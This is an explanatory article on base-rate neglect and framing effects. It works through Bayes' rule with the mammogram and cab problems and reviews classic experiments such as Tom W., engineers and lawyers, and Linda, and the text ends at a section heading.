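# Base-rate neglect, framing effects and the heuristics behind them

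## Bayes' rule, base rates and the standard of correct judgement

Base-rate neglect and framing effects are errors that psychologists have documented in how people judge probabilities and make choices. People neglect a base rate when they judge how likely something is without giving enough weight to how common it generally is. A framing effect occurs when describing the same facts differently changes a person's judgement or choice. Research on both took its present form in the 1970s and 1980s, largely through the work of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They traced many errors of judgement to heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard calculation with an easier judgement.

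A screening problem shows the first error. Suppose 1% of forty-year-old women who attend routine breast screening have cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and 9.6% of those who do not. Many doctors have estimated that a woman with a positive result has a 70% to 80% chance of having cancer, but the correct figure is about 7.8%. The problem comes from David Eddy's 1982 work on probabilistic reasoning in medicine. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, adapted it into the wording that most later researchers use.

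To see the second error, imagine a new treatment for a rare disease. Some people read that 85% of patients survive at least five years, and others read that 15% die within five years. Both sentences report the same outcome. Yet people typically rate a treatment more highly when they read the survival figure, according to a review of such studies by McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*.

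Calling either response an error requires a standard of correct judgement, which psychologists call a normative model. It describes how people ought to judge or choose, and researchers compare actual behaviour with it. Researchers use Bayes' rule, a mathematical theorem, as the standard for the screening problem, and description invariance, a principle of consistency, for the treatment problem.

### Bayes' rule

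The screening calculation uses three numbers. The base rate, or prior, is how common the condition is in the relevant population before considering any evidence about the individual case, here 1%. The hit rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 80%. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that the test flags, here 9.6%. The calculation gives the posterior, which is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. For a positive test result, the posterior equals the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases.

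Write H for the hypothesis that the woman has cancer, ¬H for the hypothesis that she does not, and D for the positive result. P(D|H) then means the probability of a positive result given cancer, and P(H|D) the probability of cancer given a positive result. There are two ways to work out the chance that a woman both has cancer and tests positive. One can start from the women with cancer and take the fraction who test positive, P(H) × P(D|H). Or one can start from the women who test positive and take the fraction who have cancer, P(D) × P(H|D). Both products pick out the same women, so they are equal, and dividing by P(D) gives Bayes' rule:

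P(H|D) = P(H) × P(D|H) / P(D)

Textbook problems rarely state P(D), the overall chance of a positive result, as Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, point out. The solver has to build it by adding together the two groups of women who can test positive, those with cancer and those without:

P(D) = P(H) × P(D|H) + P(¬H) × P(D|¬H)

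This sum then takes the place of P(D) at the bottom of the fraction.

Now the numbers. Of all the women screened, 0.8% have cancer and test positive (1% × 80%), and about 9.5% have no cancer and test positive anyway (99% × 9.6%). So:

P(H|D) = 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.095) ≈ 0.078

Sirock, Vogel and Seufert (2026) work through the same calculation in *Analyzing and supporting mental representations and strategies in solving Bayesian problems* and call the result counterintuitively low. It is low because women without cancer outnumber women with cancer by 99 to 1, so a modest error rate in the larger group produces about twelve false alarms for every true case the test finds. Few people reach the right answer unaided. Fenwick and colleagues cite estimates as low as 4% for the share of correct answers when problems state the numbers as probabilities.

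A second form of the rule makes the part that each number plays easier to see. The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 1% base rate means prior odds of 1 to 99. Write Bayes' rule once for H and once for ¬H, divide the first equation by the second, and P(D) cancels:

P(H|D) / P(¬H|D) = [P(D|H) / P(D|¬H)] × [P(H) / P(¬H)]

In words, posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* sets out both forms as rules of inference.) For the mammogram the ratio is 0.80 / 0.096, or about 8.3. Everything the calculation needs to know about the test sits in that one figure, and everything about the population sits in the prior odds. Changing the base rate while leaving the test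 alone gives these results:

| Base rate | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 0.084 to 1 | 7.8% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 0.93 to 1 | 48% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 8.3 to 1 | 89% |

With this test, a positive result is more likely to be right than wrong only where the base rate is above about 10.7%. Even people who use tests at work can easily miss this dependence. In 1986, Windeler and Köbberling posted a questionnaire to family doctors, surgeons, internists and gynaecologists in Germany. *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts* (Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 2004) reports that only 13 of the 50 who replied realised that the positive predictive value rises when a disease becomes more common.

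How might someone arrive at 70% or 80% in the original problem? One possibility is that they leave the base rate out. Mandel (2014), in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, shows what follows: 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.096), or about 89%. This is the bottom row of the table. Ignoring the base rate amounts to treating a rare disease as one that half the women have. (Base-rate neglect also covers the milder case of a person who uses the base rate but gives it less weight than Bayes' rule requires.)

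The other possibility is the inverse fallacy, in which people mistake the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis for the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. They hear that 80% of women with cancer test positive and conclude that 80% of women who test positive have cancer. Eddy favoured this explanation. In his version of the problem the hit rate was 79%, which makes the correct answer 7.7%, and he reported that 95 of 100 doctors gave estimates between 70% and 80%. Those answers are closer to 79% than to 89%. But Eddy's survey was informal, and he did not specify which doctors he had asked, so it is poor evidence of how common the mistake is among doctors.

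Villejoubert and Mandel (2002), in *The inverse fallacy*, tested the idea more directly. They gave 45 participants a series of problems and asked for both P(H|D) and P(¬H|D), which must add up to 100%. If a person swaps each probability for its inverse, the two answers usually won't add up to 100%. In the screening problem, the answers would be 80% for cancer and 9.6% for no cancer, a total of 89.6%. The inverse probabilities predicted both how far participants' answers strayed from Bayes' rule and how far the total of the paired answers strayed from 100%. Ignoring the base rate would not explain the second result, because a person who did only that would answer 89% for cancer and 11% for no cancer, which add up to 100%.

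Bayes' rule specifies how to combine the numbers but not which base rate to start from. Any person belongs to indefinitely many groups, and the psychologist Craig McKenzie, reviewing the field in a handbook chapter, stressed that there is no generally accepted way to pick the right one. Mandel illustrates this with the screening problem. If the patient were a real woman with several characteristics that raise her risk, the 1% figure for all women of her age would be too low a starting point. If her own prior were 2%, the same positive result would mean a probability of about 14.5%, nearly double the textbook answer. The textbook problem avoids this difficulty because its patient has no characteristics beyond her age and test result. Mandel also finds it ironic that researchers equate the stated base rate with participants' prior beliefs and then report that participants ignore it, which would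 mean that people ignore their own beliefs.

### Description invariance

Description invariance requires that equivalent descriptions of the same facts lead to the same judgement or choice. For example, a person should give a treatment the same rating whether it is described as "85% survive" or "15% die". Neither Bayes' rule nor description invariance determines whether that rating should be six or eight out of ten, which depends on what the person values.

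In their 1986 report *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman ranked this principle, invariance, first among the assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. When people's choices did not fit the theory, several theorists had dropped cancellation, which says that a choice should depend only on the states of the world in which the options differ. A few had dropped transitivity, which forbids preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. None had dropped invariance, and most did not even list it as an axiom. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who did discuss it, called it extensionality.

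The case for the principle starts with the idea that people choose among outcomes, which a change of wording does not alter. Eighty-five of every hundred patients live and fifteen die, whether the leaflet gives the number who live or the number who die. If someone would accept the treatment after reading one version and refuse it after reading the other, their decision depends on which wording the leaflet's author chose.

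Tversky and Kahneman also showed that violations can cost people money by their own standards. They asked 150 people to make two choices at once. In the first, 84% took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, the two popular options give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular options give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so the gain is larger and the loss smaller at the same odds. Seventy-three per cent of respondents chose the worse pair and 3% the better one. When the experimenters presented the gambles already combined, everyone chose the better one. It is hard to defend both sets of answers, and the respondents were very surprised to learn what they had done.

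The treatment example is less clear-cut, because neither rating of the treatment is obviously worse than the other. McKenzie and colleagues argue that invariance is a sound standard only under two assumptions. The first is that a rational person's preferences are complete, so that for any two options the person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If someone has no settled preference, choosing one option under one wording and the other under another need not be a mistake. The second is that the wording itself carries no relevant information. "85% survive" and "15% die" are logically equivalent, but a listener may still learn something from which one the speaker chooses. McKenzie and colleagues therefore want the test to be whether two descriptions convey the same information.

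Sarah Fisher, writing in *Economics and Philosophy*, adds that it matters whether people recognise two descriptions as equivalent. Tversky and Kahneman partly anticipated this, since their principle applies to descriptions that a person would see as equivalent on reflection. But they required people to follow it "even without the benefit of such reflection", and Fisher's argument challenges that requirement.

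### The intuitive statistician and its critics

The idea that people fall short of these standards is fairly recent. Enlightenment mathematicians thought the laws of probability described how sensible people already reasoned. Pierre-Simon Laplace called probability theory "nothing more than good sense reduced to a calculus", though he may also have been the first to describe the base-rate fallacy. In 1955 the psychologists Meehl and Rosen complained that almost all research on psychological tests left out the base rate, but they were criticising researchers, not ordinary people.

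Experiments on whether people follow Bayes' rule began in the 1960s, mostly in Ward Edwards's group at the University of Michigan. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, describe the typical task. The participant imagines two bookbags of 100 poker chips, one with 70 red and 30 blue, the other with 70 blue and 30 red. A coin flip selects a bag. The experimenter then shows 12 chips, drawn from that bag one at a time with replacement, and after each chip the participant estimates the probability that the bag is the mostly red one. After the last chip, the participant learns which bag it was and a new round begins, so one participant could produce hundreds of estimates.

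The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the correct answers quickly. The coin makes the prior odds 1 to 1. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 70/30, and each blue chip divides them by the same factor. After eight red chips and four blue, the odds on the mostly red bag are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%.

People revised their estimates in the right direction but not far enough. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) found this in three experiments and called it conservatism. The effect did not depend on the prior probabilities or on how many chips people had seen, and it was smaller when each chip was weaker evidence. Two years later, in *Conservatism in human information processing*, Edwards estimated that people need "anywhere from two to five observations" to change their opinion as much as one observation should. By that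 rule of thumb, a person who saw the eight-and-four sample would give an estimate between 66% and 84% instead of 97%. He thought most of the error came from aggregation, meaning that people understood each chip by itself but went wrong in combining it with the others.

Edwards still took a mostly favourable view of human judgement, since opinions changed in an orderly way and roughly in proportion to what Bayes' rule prescribed. Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reached a similar verdict in 1967, after reviewing 110 articles with more than 160 experiments on averages, correlations, probabilities and similar topics. They concluded that probability theory and statistics could serve as the basis for psychological models of human inference, and described man as an "intuitive statistician".

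Tversky had worked in Edwards's laboratory before he joined the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where Kahneman invited him to present the Michigan findings to a seminar. Kahneman did not believe them. He later recalled that he knew his own statistical intuitions were bad and did not think he was stupider than anyone else. By 1972 the two had published their own version of the bookbag task and concluded that man "is not Bayesian at all".

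This differed from the conservatism Edwards had described, in which people give too little weight to the likelihood ratio. In base-rate neglect, they give too little weight to the prior odds. The coin-flip task could not have revealed this error, because its prior odds were 1 to 1, and ignoring such odds gives the same answer as using them. Tversky and Kahneman soon turned to problems with unequal base rates, such as judging whether a man drawn from a group of engineers and lawyers is an engineer.

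They had also changed the method. Their participants read a short description and gave one answer, instead of seeing a series of chips and making a series of estimates. Lejarraga and Hertwig think this helps explain why two research programmes reached opposite conclusions within seven years, though they say it is probably not the only cause. Only people who watch the chips come out can correct their estimates as they go. Neither side at the time seems to have asked what conditions would produce conservatism in one task and base-rate neglect in another.

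The new view quickly prevailed. Tversky and Kahneman brought their findings together in a July 1973 research bulletin, *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, arguing that people estimate probabilities with a small number of heuristics that often work but sometimes lead to large, predictable errors. The version that *Science* published in 1974 had been cited 15,159 times by August 2020, compared with 497 times for Peterson and Beach. In 1977 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel dismissed conservatism as a fluke of Edwards's method, and in 1980 she wrote that the reality and generality of the base-rate fallacy were "matters of established fact".

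## The experiments that established base-rate neglect

Most of the evidence for base-rate neglect comes from short written problems. Participants know a base rate, from the text or from general knowledge, and are given some evidence about one person or event. People who neglect the base rate completely give the same answer whatever it is, while people who underweight it adjust their answer too little when it changes. A single wrong answer is often consistent with both, so the most useful experiments change only the base rate.

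### Tom W.

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, began with a question whose answer could not be calculated. They wrote a description of a graduate student called Tom W., who is very intelligent but not very creative. He likes order and tidy systems, writes dull prose with an occasional bad pun or touch of science fiction, and has little sympathy for other people.

Three groups then considered nine fields of graduate study. The first, 69 people who never saw the sketch, guessed what percentage of American first-year graduate students were in each field. The second, 65 people, read the sketch and ranked the fields by how similar Tom W. was to a typical student in each. The third, 114 psychology graduate students at three universities, read the sketch and a note saying that a psychologist had written it during Tom's last year of high school, using projective tests,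 which infer personality from how someone interprets ambiguous material. They ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them now.

| Field | Guessed share of students | Average similarity rank | Average likelihood rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Business administration | 15% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Physical and life sciences | 12% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
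| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Law | 9% | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 8% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

The likelihood ranks almost matched the similarity ranks, with a correlation of .97. Their correlation with the guessed base rates was −.65, so the fields that people thought likelier for Tom tended to be the smaller ones. More than 95% of the psychology students thought he was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, even though the first group had guessed that humanities and education had nearly three times as many students.

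The correlation of −.65 mostly reflects the choice of sketch, rather than people using base rates backwards. Tom resembles students in small fields, so the similarity ranks in the table have about as strong a negative correlation with the base rates. Comparing the last two columns is a better test. If the psychology students had given base rates some weight, the large fields should have ranked higher for likelihood than for similarity. Humanities and education ranked slightly lower, as did business administration, and social science ranked about the same.

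By Bayes' rule, ranking computer science above humanities and education was a mistake unless the sketch was more than about 2.9 times as probable for a student of the first as for a student of the second. Kahneman and Tversky therefore asked the psychology students how often a first choice based on projective tests would be correct. The median answer was 23%, compared with 53% for predictions based on high school students' own accounts of their interests and plans. Going by the first group's guesses, always naming humanities and education would be right 20% of the time without the sketch, so the psychology students had relied on evidence that, by their own estimate, was hardly better than none.

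The students also found the sketch hard to give up. In an earlier research bulletin, also titled *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1972) report telling them that Tom W. was in fact training to teach disabled children and asking for a brief theory of how his personality had led him there. Only 24% mentioned that the psychologist's description might be inaccurate. Most based their explanation on it, for example by pointing to Tom's "deep moral sense".

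A second study tested whether people rely more on base rates when they are told that the descriptions are weaker evidence. Participants read five sketches of ninth-grade boys, all now graduate students, and again ranked the nine fields. Fifty-five participants were told that students like themselves made correct predictions from such sketches in about 55% of cases, and another 50 were told that the figure was about 27%. Predictions should be closer to the base rates when the evidence is weaker, so the second group's rankings should have followed the base rates more closely. But the average correlation between a person's rankings and the base rates was .13 in the high-accuracy group and .16 in the low-accuracy group, a difference well within chance. The lower figure did reduce people's average confidence in their first choices, from 70% to 56%, but this was still about twice the success rate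 they had just read.

Participants then ranked the fields for a sixth student, Don, about whom they knew nothing else. This time the average rankings correlated .74 with the base rates. Participants evidently had a fair idea of which fields were large, but did not use it when they had a description of the student.

These results fit complete neglect but cannot establish it, because a person can lower their probability estimate for computer science a lot and still rank it first. The participants also had to supply the base rates from memory.

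### Engineers and lawyers

The next experiment in the 1973 paper removed both problems by stating the base rate and asking for a probability. Eighty-five people read that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. Another 86 read the same instructions with 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then saw the same five descriptions, supposedly chosen at random from the hundred. Half of each group estimated the probability that each man was an engineer, and the other half estimated the probability that he was a lawyer, which made no difference to the results. Kahneman and Tversky promised a bonus for estimates close to those of an expert panel.

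One of the men, Jack, is 45 and married with four children. He is careful and conservative, has no interest in politics, and spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. He sounds like an engineer, but nobody knows how much more often such a description fits an engineer than a lawyer. Without that likelihood ratio, nobody can calculate the probability that Jack is an engineer.

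The comparison between the two groups makes the ratio unnecessary. Call it R. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the first group's odds that Jack is an engineer should be R × 30/70, and the second group's should be R × 70/30. Dividing the second by the first cancels R:

(R × 70/30) / (R × 30/70) = 49/9 ≈ 5.44

So however informative the description is, the second group's odds should be 5.44 times the first group's. If the first group answers 10%, 50% or 90%, the second should answer 38%, 84% or 98%, respectively. The method tests only whether the two groups' answers differ by the right amount, so it works for any interpretation of a description, provided that both groups share that interpretation and believe that the selection was random.

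The two groups' median answers to each description were nearly the same. Averaged over the five descriptions, the probability of "engineer" was 50% in the group with 30 engineers and 55% in the group with 70. The difference was statistically significant (p < .01), so the participants as a group gave the base rate some weight, but very little. Moving from 50% to 55% multiplies the odds by 1.2, when Bayes' rule requires a factor of 5.4.

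The averages in the paper are also consistent with either everyone adjusting a little for the base rate or a few people adjusting fully. Suppose the correct answer for a description is 50% in the first group and 84% in the second. If one person in seven used the base rate correctly and the other six ignored it, the group averages would differ by about five points. A small adjustment by everyone could produce the same difference. Kahneman and Tversky called the effect of the base rate slight and wrote that people "largely ignored" it. A year later, in their *Science* article, they changed this to "effectively ignored".

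Another question was about a man chosen at random, with no description. The median answers were 30% and 70%, which were correct for the two groups. A further question described Dick, a married man of 30 with no children, who is able and motivated, likely to succeed in his field and popular with his colleagues. Nothing in this description favours engineering or law, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the correct answers are again 30% and 70%, but the median answer in both groups was 50%.

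The description of Dick is the paper's best evidence of complete neglect, at least for the typical participant, because the median estimate was 50% whether engineers made up 30% or 70% of the group. The same people answered 30% or 70% for the man without a description, about whom they knew even less, so "50%" probably wasn't just their way of saying "I can't tell".

Chan and Feldman (2024), in *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions*, set out a plan to repeat all seven studies in the 1973 paper with American participants from an online panel. They knew of no earlier attempt to replicate all seven together. The project is a registered report, so reviewers assess the methods before data collection. *Reply to PCIRR decision letter reviews #609* gives a target of 800 participants and a significance threshold of .005, which is stricter than usual because of the number of comparisons.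 It classes the engineer-lawyer study as a close replication and the two studies of graduate fields as looser, conceptual replications.

The results in these two documents are placeholders. Chan and Feldman filled in the analyses with randomly generated answers to show reviewers what the finished paper would look like. The placeholders include a Bayes factor (a measure of how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another) of about 9 for the hypothesis that the share of engineers has no effect on people's judgements, which a reader could easily mistake for a finding. Neither document has a real result to compare with the five-point difference of 1973.

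### The cab problem

The third classic problem has no personality descriptions. In a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the 1972 bulletin, Kahneman and Tversky gave 36 people only this information and asked how likely it was that the cab was Blue. The median answer was 80%, close to the base rate. Another 35 people were also told that a witness had identified the cab as Green, and that a court had found that the witness could correctly identify the colours at night four times out of five. The correct answer is then 59%, but their median answer for Blue was 20%, which is what the witness's accuracy alone would imply.

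Later versions usually ask for the probability that the cab was Green, as the witness said. There are two ways for the witness to say "Green". The cab can be Green and the witness right, or it can be Blue and the witness wrong:

Green cab, correct report: 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12

Blue cab, mistaken report: 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17

P(Green | "Green") = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17) ≈ 0.41

Even after the testimony, the cab is more likely to be Blue.

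Bar-Hillel (1977) gave this version to 52 people in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, a technical report that preceded her better-known 1980 article. The median and most common answer were both 80%, the answer given by 36% of participants. Only about 10% came close to 41%. Including participants from Kahneman and Tversky and from a 1976 study by Lyon and Slovic, 147 people had answered essentially the same problem, and the median and most common answer were still 80%. The typical answer therefore held up in three studies, though they were small by current standards.

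The witness's 80% accuracy is an average over all the cabs the witness might see. It is an appealing answer because the witness has just named a colour and gets colours right 80% of the time, but someone who knows which colour was named should use the figure for that colour. Because most cabs are Blue, the witness would call 71% of the city's cabs Blue and be right about 96% of those, but would call the other 29% Green and be right about only 41% of them.

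Lyon and Slovic, and separately Bar-Hillel, tried many variations on about 350 people. They put the witness before the base rate, swapped the colours, asked for the chance that the witness was wrong, and changed the proportions of cabs and the witness's accuracy. In one version, from unpublished work by Kahneman and Tversky, words such as "most" and "rarely" replaced the numbers. The typical answer reflected the witness's accuracy in every version. In some versions, up to 70% of participants gave the witness's accuracy as their answer.

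Two of these changes are more informative than the original problem. When half the cabs are Green, the typical answer of 80% is correct. But the typical answer was also 80% when 15% of the cabs were Green, although the correct answer is then only about half as high, as we would expect if people ignored the base rate completely. When the witness says that the cab belonged to the larger company, the correct answer is 96%, so people who neglect the base rate and answer 80% trust the testimony too little rather than too much.

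The standard cab problem is less useful for working out how people reach 80%. People who leave out the base rate but otherwise follow Bayes' rule get 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20), or 80%. People who commit the inverse fallacy give the witness's hit rate, which is also 80%. The two errors produce the same answer because the witness is equally accurate for both colours. Also, not every participant fits the label "base-rate neglect". In Bar-Hillel's sample of 52, nearly two-thirds gave an answer other than 80%, and some of them may have used the base rate but given it too little weight.

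Bar-Hillel wrote a problem without a witness to test whether people might neglect base rates because they are reluctant to overrule someone who was there. Among people aged 25 to 35, 80% are married and 20% single, and the percentage who die by suicide is three times as high among the single as among the married. Out of 100 suicides, how many were single? The odds are 20/80 × 3, or 3 to 4, so the answer is about 43. Of 37 people, 16 answered 75, the figure that follows from the threefold difference alone, and only six gave an answer between 30 and 50. Across 14 variations with some 600 people, people still most often gave an answer that left out the shares of married and single people.

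A careless reader could reason correctly and still answer 75 if they took the problem to mean that the *number* of suicides was three times as high. Bar-Hillel also checked for this misreading by giving explicit suicide rates for the two groups, 5% and 15% of deaths, and the answers looked much the same.

Bar-Hillel also added a second witness to the cab problem, to test whether people neglect the base rate because they cannot combine two uncertain pieces of information. One witness, right 80% of the time, said the cab was Green, and the other, right 70% of the time, said it was Blue. Fourteen of 27 people put the chance that the cab was Green at 55%, halfway between the 80% implied by the first witness and the 30% implied by the second, and all but one of the rest were within five points of that. When both witnesses said Green, 24 of 29 people answered 75%, again the midpoint. Averaging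 is wrong here, since the correct answers are about 23% and 62% if the witnesses err independently. But people's answers show that they can take account of two uncertain sources at once, and that in this problem they left out the base rate while doing so. Bar-Hillel's explanation was that they thought the base rate irrelevant.

Her last experiment went back to the kind of task Edwards had used to demonstrate conservatism. Participants imagined ten urns of beads, some with 75% blue beads and the rest with 75% red. They then imagined that someone picked an urn at random and drew four beads from it, and they estimated the probability that the urn was mostly blue.

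| Mostly blue urns, out of ten | Beads drawn | Correct answer | Most common answer | People who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 blue, 1 red | 97% | 75% | 14 of 54 |
| 5 | 3 blue, 1 red | 90% | 75% | 20 of 50 |
| 8 | 1 blue, 3 red | 31% | 25% | 13 of 53 |
| 5 | 1 blue, 3 red | 10% | 25% | 6 of 20 |

The most common answer was the share of blue beads in the draw, and it stayed the same whether there were eight blue urns or five. In the first row that answer is far too cautious, as Edwards would have predicted. In the third it is slightly too extreme, because a person who starts at 80% should come down only to 31%, not to 25%. Bar-Hillel concluded that an experimenter could produce either error by choosing the numbers. This helps explain how two groups of researchers had reached opposite conclusions, though in three of the four versions fewer than a third of the participants answered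 with the share of blue beads.

### Doctors and diagnostic tests

The people in these studies had no particular reason to know about base rates, whereas doctors interpret test results as part of their job. In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* how 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals answered a question about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a false positive rate of 5%. They were asked how likely it was that someone with a positive result had the disease, knowing nothing about the person's symptoms.

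The question leaves out the hit rate, so a solver has to assume one. If the test catches every case, 1,000 people will produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2%. Eleven of the 60 got this right. The most common answer, from 27 people, was 95%.

That answer could come from several mistakes. Leaving out the base rate gives 1 / (1 + 0.05), or 95%. So does subtracting the false positive rate from 100% and treating the result as the chance of disease. Someone could also misread "false positive rate" as the share of positive results that are false, in which case 95% would be correct. The study is good evidence that most of these people could not interpret the test from the numbers they had, but weaker evidence of what they did with the base rate.

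Eddy's mammogram problem gives the hit rate and avoids the coincidence of numbers, but his survey of doctors was informal. More recent studies describe their samples better. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, tested 30 physicians from two German hospitals and 56 psychology and medical students on eight diagnostic problems that gave the numbers as percentages. In the first four, participants had to produce the probability themselves. In both groups, between 80% and 93% of participants got each of these wrong. The physicians' error rates are at least as high as the 79% that Gigerenzer and colleagues found among 160 gynaecologists.

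In the other four problems, participants chose from four options, so random guessing would produce 75% wrong answers. On the breast cancer problem, 69% of the physicians and 91% of the students chose wrongly. The students did worse than chance, which suggests that they favored a particular wrong answer.

Hefter and colleagues counted an open answer as correct only if it matched Bayes' rule, apart from minor rounding. A physician who slightly underweighted the base rate therefore counted as wrong, just like one who ignored it. The error rates show how rarely people reached the right answer, but they don't show how far off the others were.

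The researchers also asked how certain people were of each answer, and combined certainty with correctness in a score from −4 (wrong and very certain) to +4 (right and very certain). Physicians averaged −0.55 and students −0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the physicians, the 19 specialists and senior physicians averaged −0.15 and the 11 residents −1.24. That gap was statistically significant, but at least 73% of the senior group were wrong on each of the four open problems. Their higher score came partly from being less certain of their wrong answers. On the diabetes problem, 79% of them were wrong, yet their average score was zero.

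## Judging probability by resemblance

The experiments show that people often give the base rate little weight, but they do not show how people judge probability instead. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people rely on representativeness, which means judging how likely something is to belong to a category by how much it resembles that category.

### How resemblance stands in for probability

Someone relying on representativeness judges how likely Tom W. is to be studying computer science by comparing the sketch of him with their picture of a typical computer science student. They find a close match and report a high probability. The size of the field doesn't affect their answer because it doesn't affect the match. If computer science had half as many students, Tom would resemble one just as much, but he would be only about half as likely to be one.

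The main evidence for this account is that the likelihood and similarity rankings for Tom nearly matched. The five sketches of ninth-grade boys gave the same result. For each boy, the average likelihood ranks correlated at least .88 with the similarity ranks, while their correlations with the base rates ranged from −.35 to .62.

Resemblance is often a reasonable guide to probability, since common things tend to seem typical. But a feature can also seem typical of a group because it distinguishes that group from others, even if few members have it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 105 Stanford students whether divorcing more than four times or voting Democratic was more representative of a Hollywood actress, and 65% chose the divorces. But of 102 other students asked which group of actresses was larger, 83% chose the Democratic voters. So people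 can tell typical from common when the question is plainly about numbers.

In *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick (2002) explained why people judge probability by similarity in terms of a general process they called attribute substitution. When a question is hard, people often answer an easier one instead, usually without noticing. For example, someone asked whether a man is more likely to be an engineer or a lawyer may instead judge which of the two he sounds more like.

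People compare things with typical examples all the time without being asked, so a judgment of resemblance is ready when they need to judge a probability. Tversky and Kahneman's example was the remark that Woody Allen's aunt had hoped he would become a dentist. The remark is mildly funny only to someone who has compared him with a typical dentist.

Availability, another heuristic from the 1970s, fits the same pattern. People judge how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, used it to explain errors in estimating frequencies and illusory correlation, the belief that two things go together when they do not. Students given a minute to list seven-letter words produced an average of 6.4 ending in "ing" but only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter, although every word of the first kind is also one of the second. Asked how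 many of each they would expect in four pages of a novel, students gave median estimates of 13.4 and 4.7.

In anchoring, people start from a number and stay too close to it, even when it is arbitrary. Tversky and Kahneman showed this by asking people to estimate how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. Of the three heuristics, they used only representativeness to explain base-rate neglect.

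### The Linda problem

Similarity and likelihood rankings might agree for some other reason, so Tversky and Kahneman looked for a case in which judging by resemblance would break a rule of probability that nobody could dispute. They chose the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Everyone who is both A and B is also B, so the combination cannot be more probable than B alone. Applying this rule requires no base rate or likelihood ratio. Resemblance does not follow this rule, because adding a detail that fits a person can make a description resemble them more.

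Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked the probability of eight statements about her, including that she is a bank teller, that she is active in the feminist movement, and that she is both.

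When 88 students ranked the statements by how much Linda resembled a typical member of each group, 85% put "feminist" above "feminist bank teller", and "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". That order is reasonable for resemblance, but people who ranked the statements by probability gave almost the same one, with a correlation of .98 between the two sets of average ranks. Between 85% and 90% thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The figure was 85% even among doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule, so the error depended on the description of her personality.

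Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to notice the rule once they saw both statements. They then tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make it obvious.

| Version of the Linda problem | Participants | Share who favoured "feminist bank teller" |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
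| The same, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each from 1 to 9, by graduate students with several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

They also showed 58 students an argument for each answer. One was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the other was that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. The second argument persuaded 65% of them.

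These figures do not measure how often people make such errors in ordinary life, since Tversky and Kahneman designed the problems to produce them. Some conjunction errors also have causes other than resemblance. In one problem, 58% of 115 students thought a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Older age makes a heart attack easier to explain, and the error rate fell to 29% when the age and the heart attack belonged to different men. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a plausible cause can lead people to overestimate a probability, much as resemblance can.

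### What the participants thought they were answering

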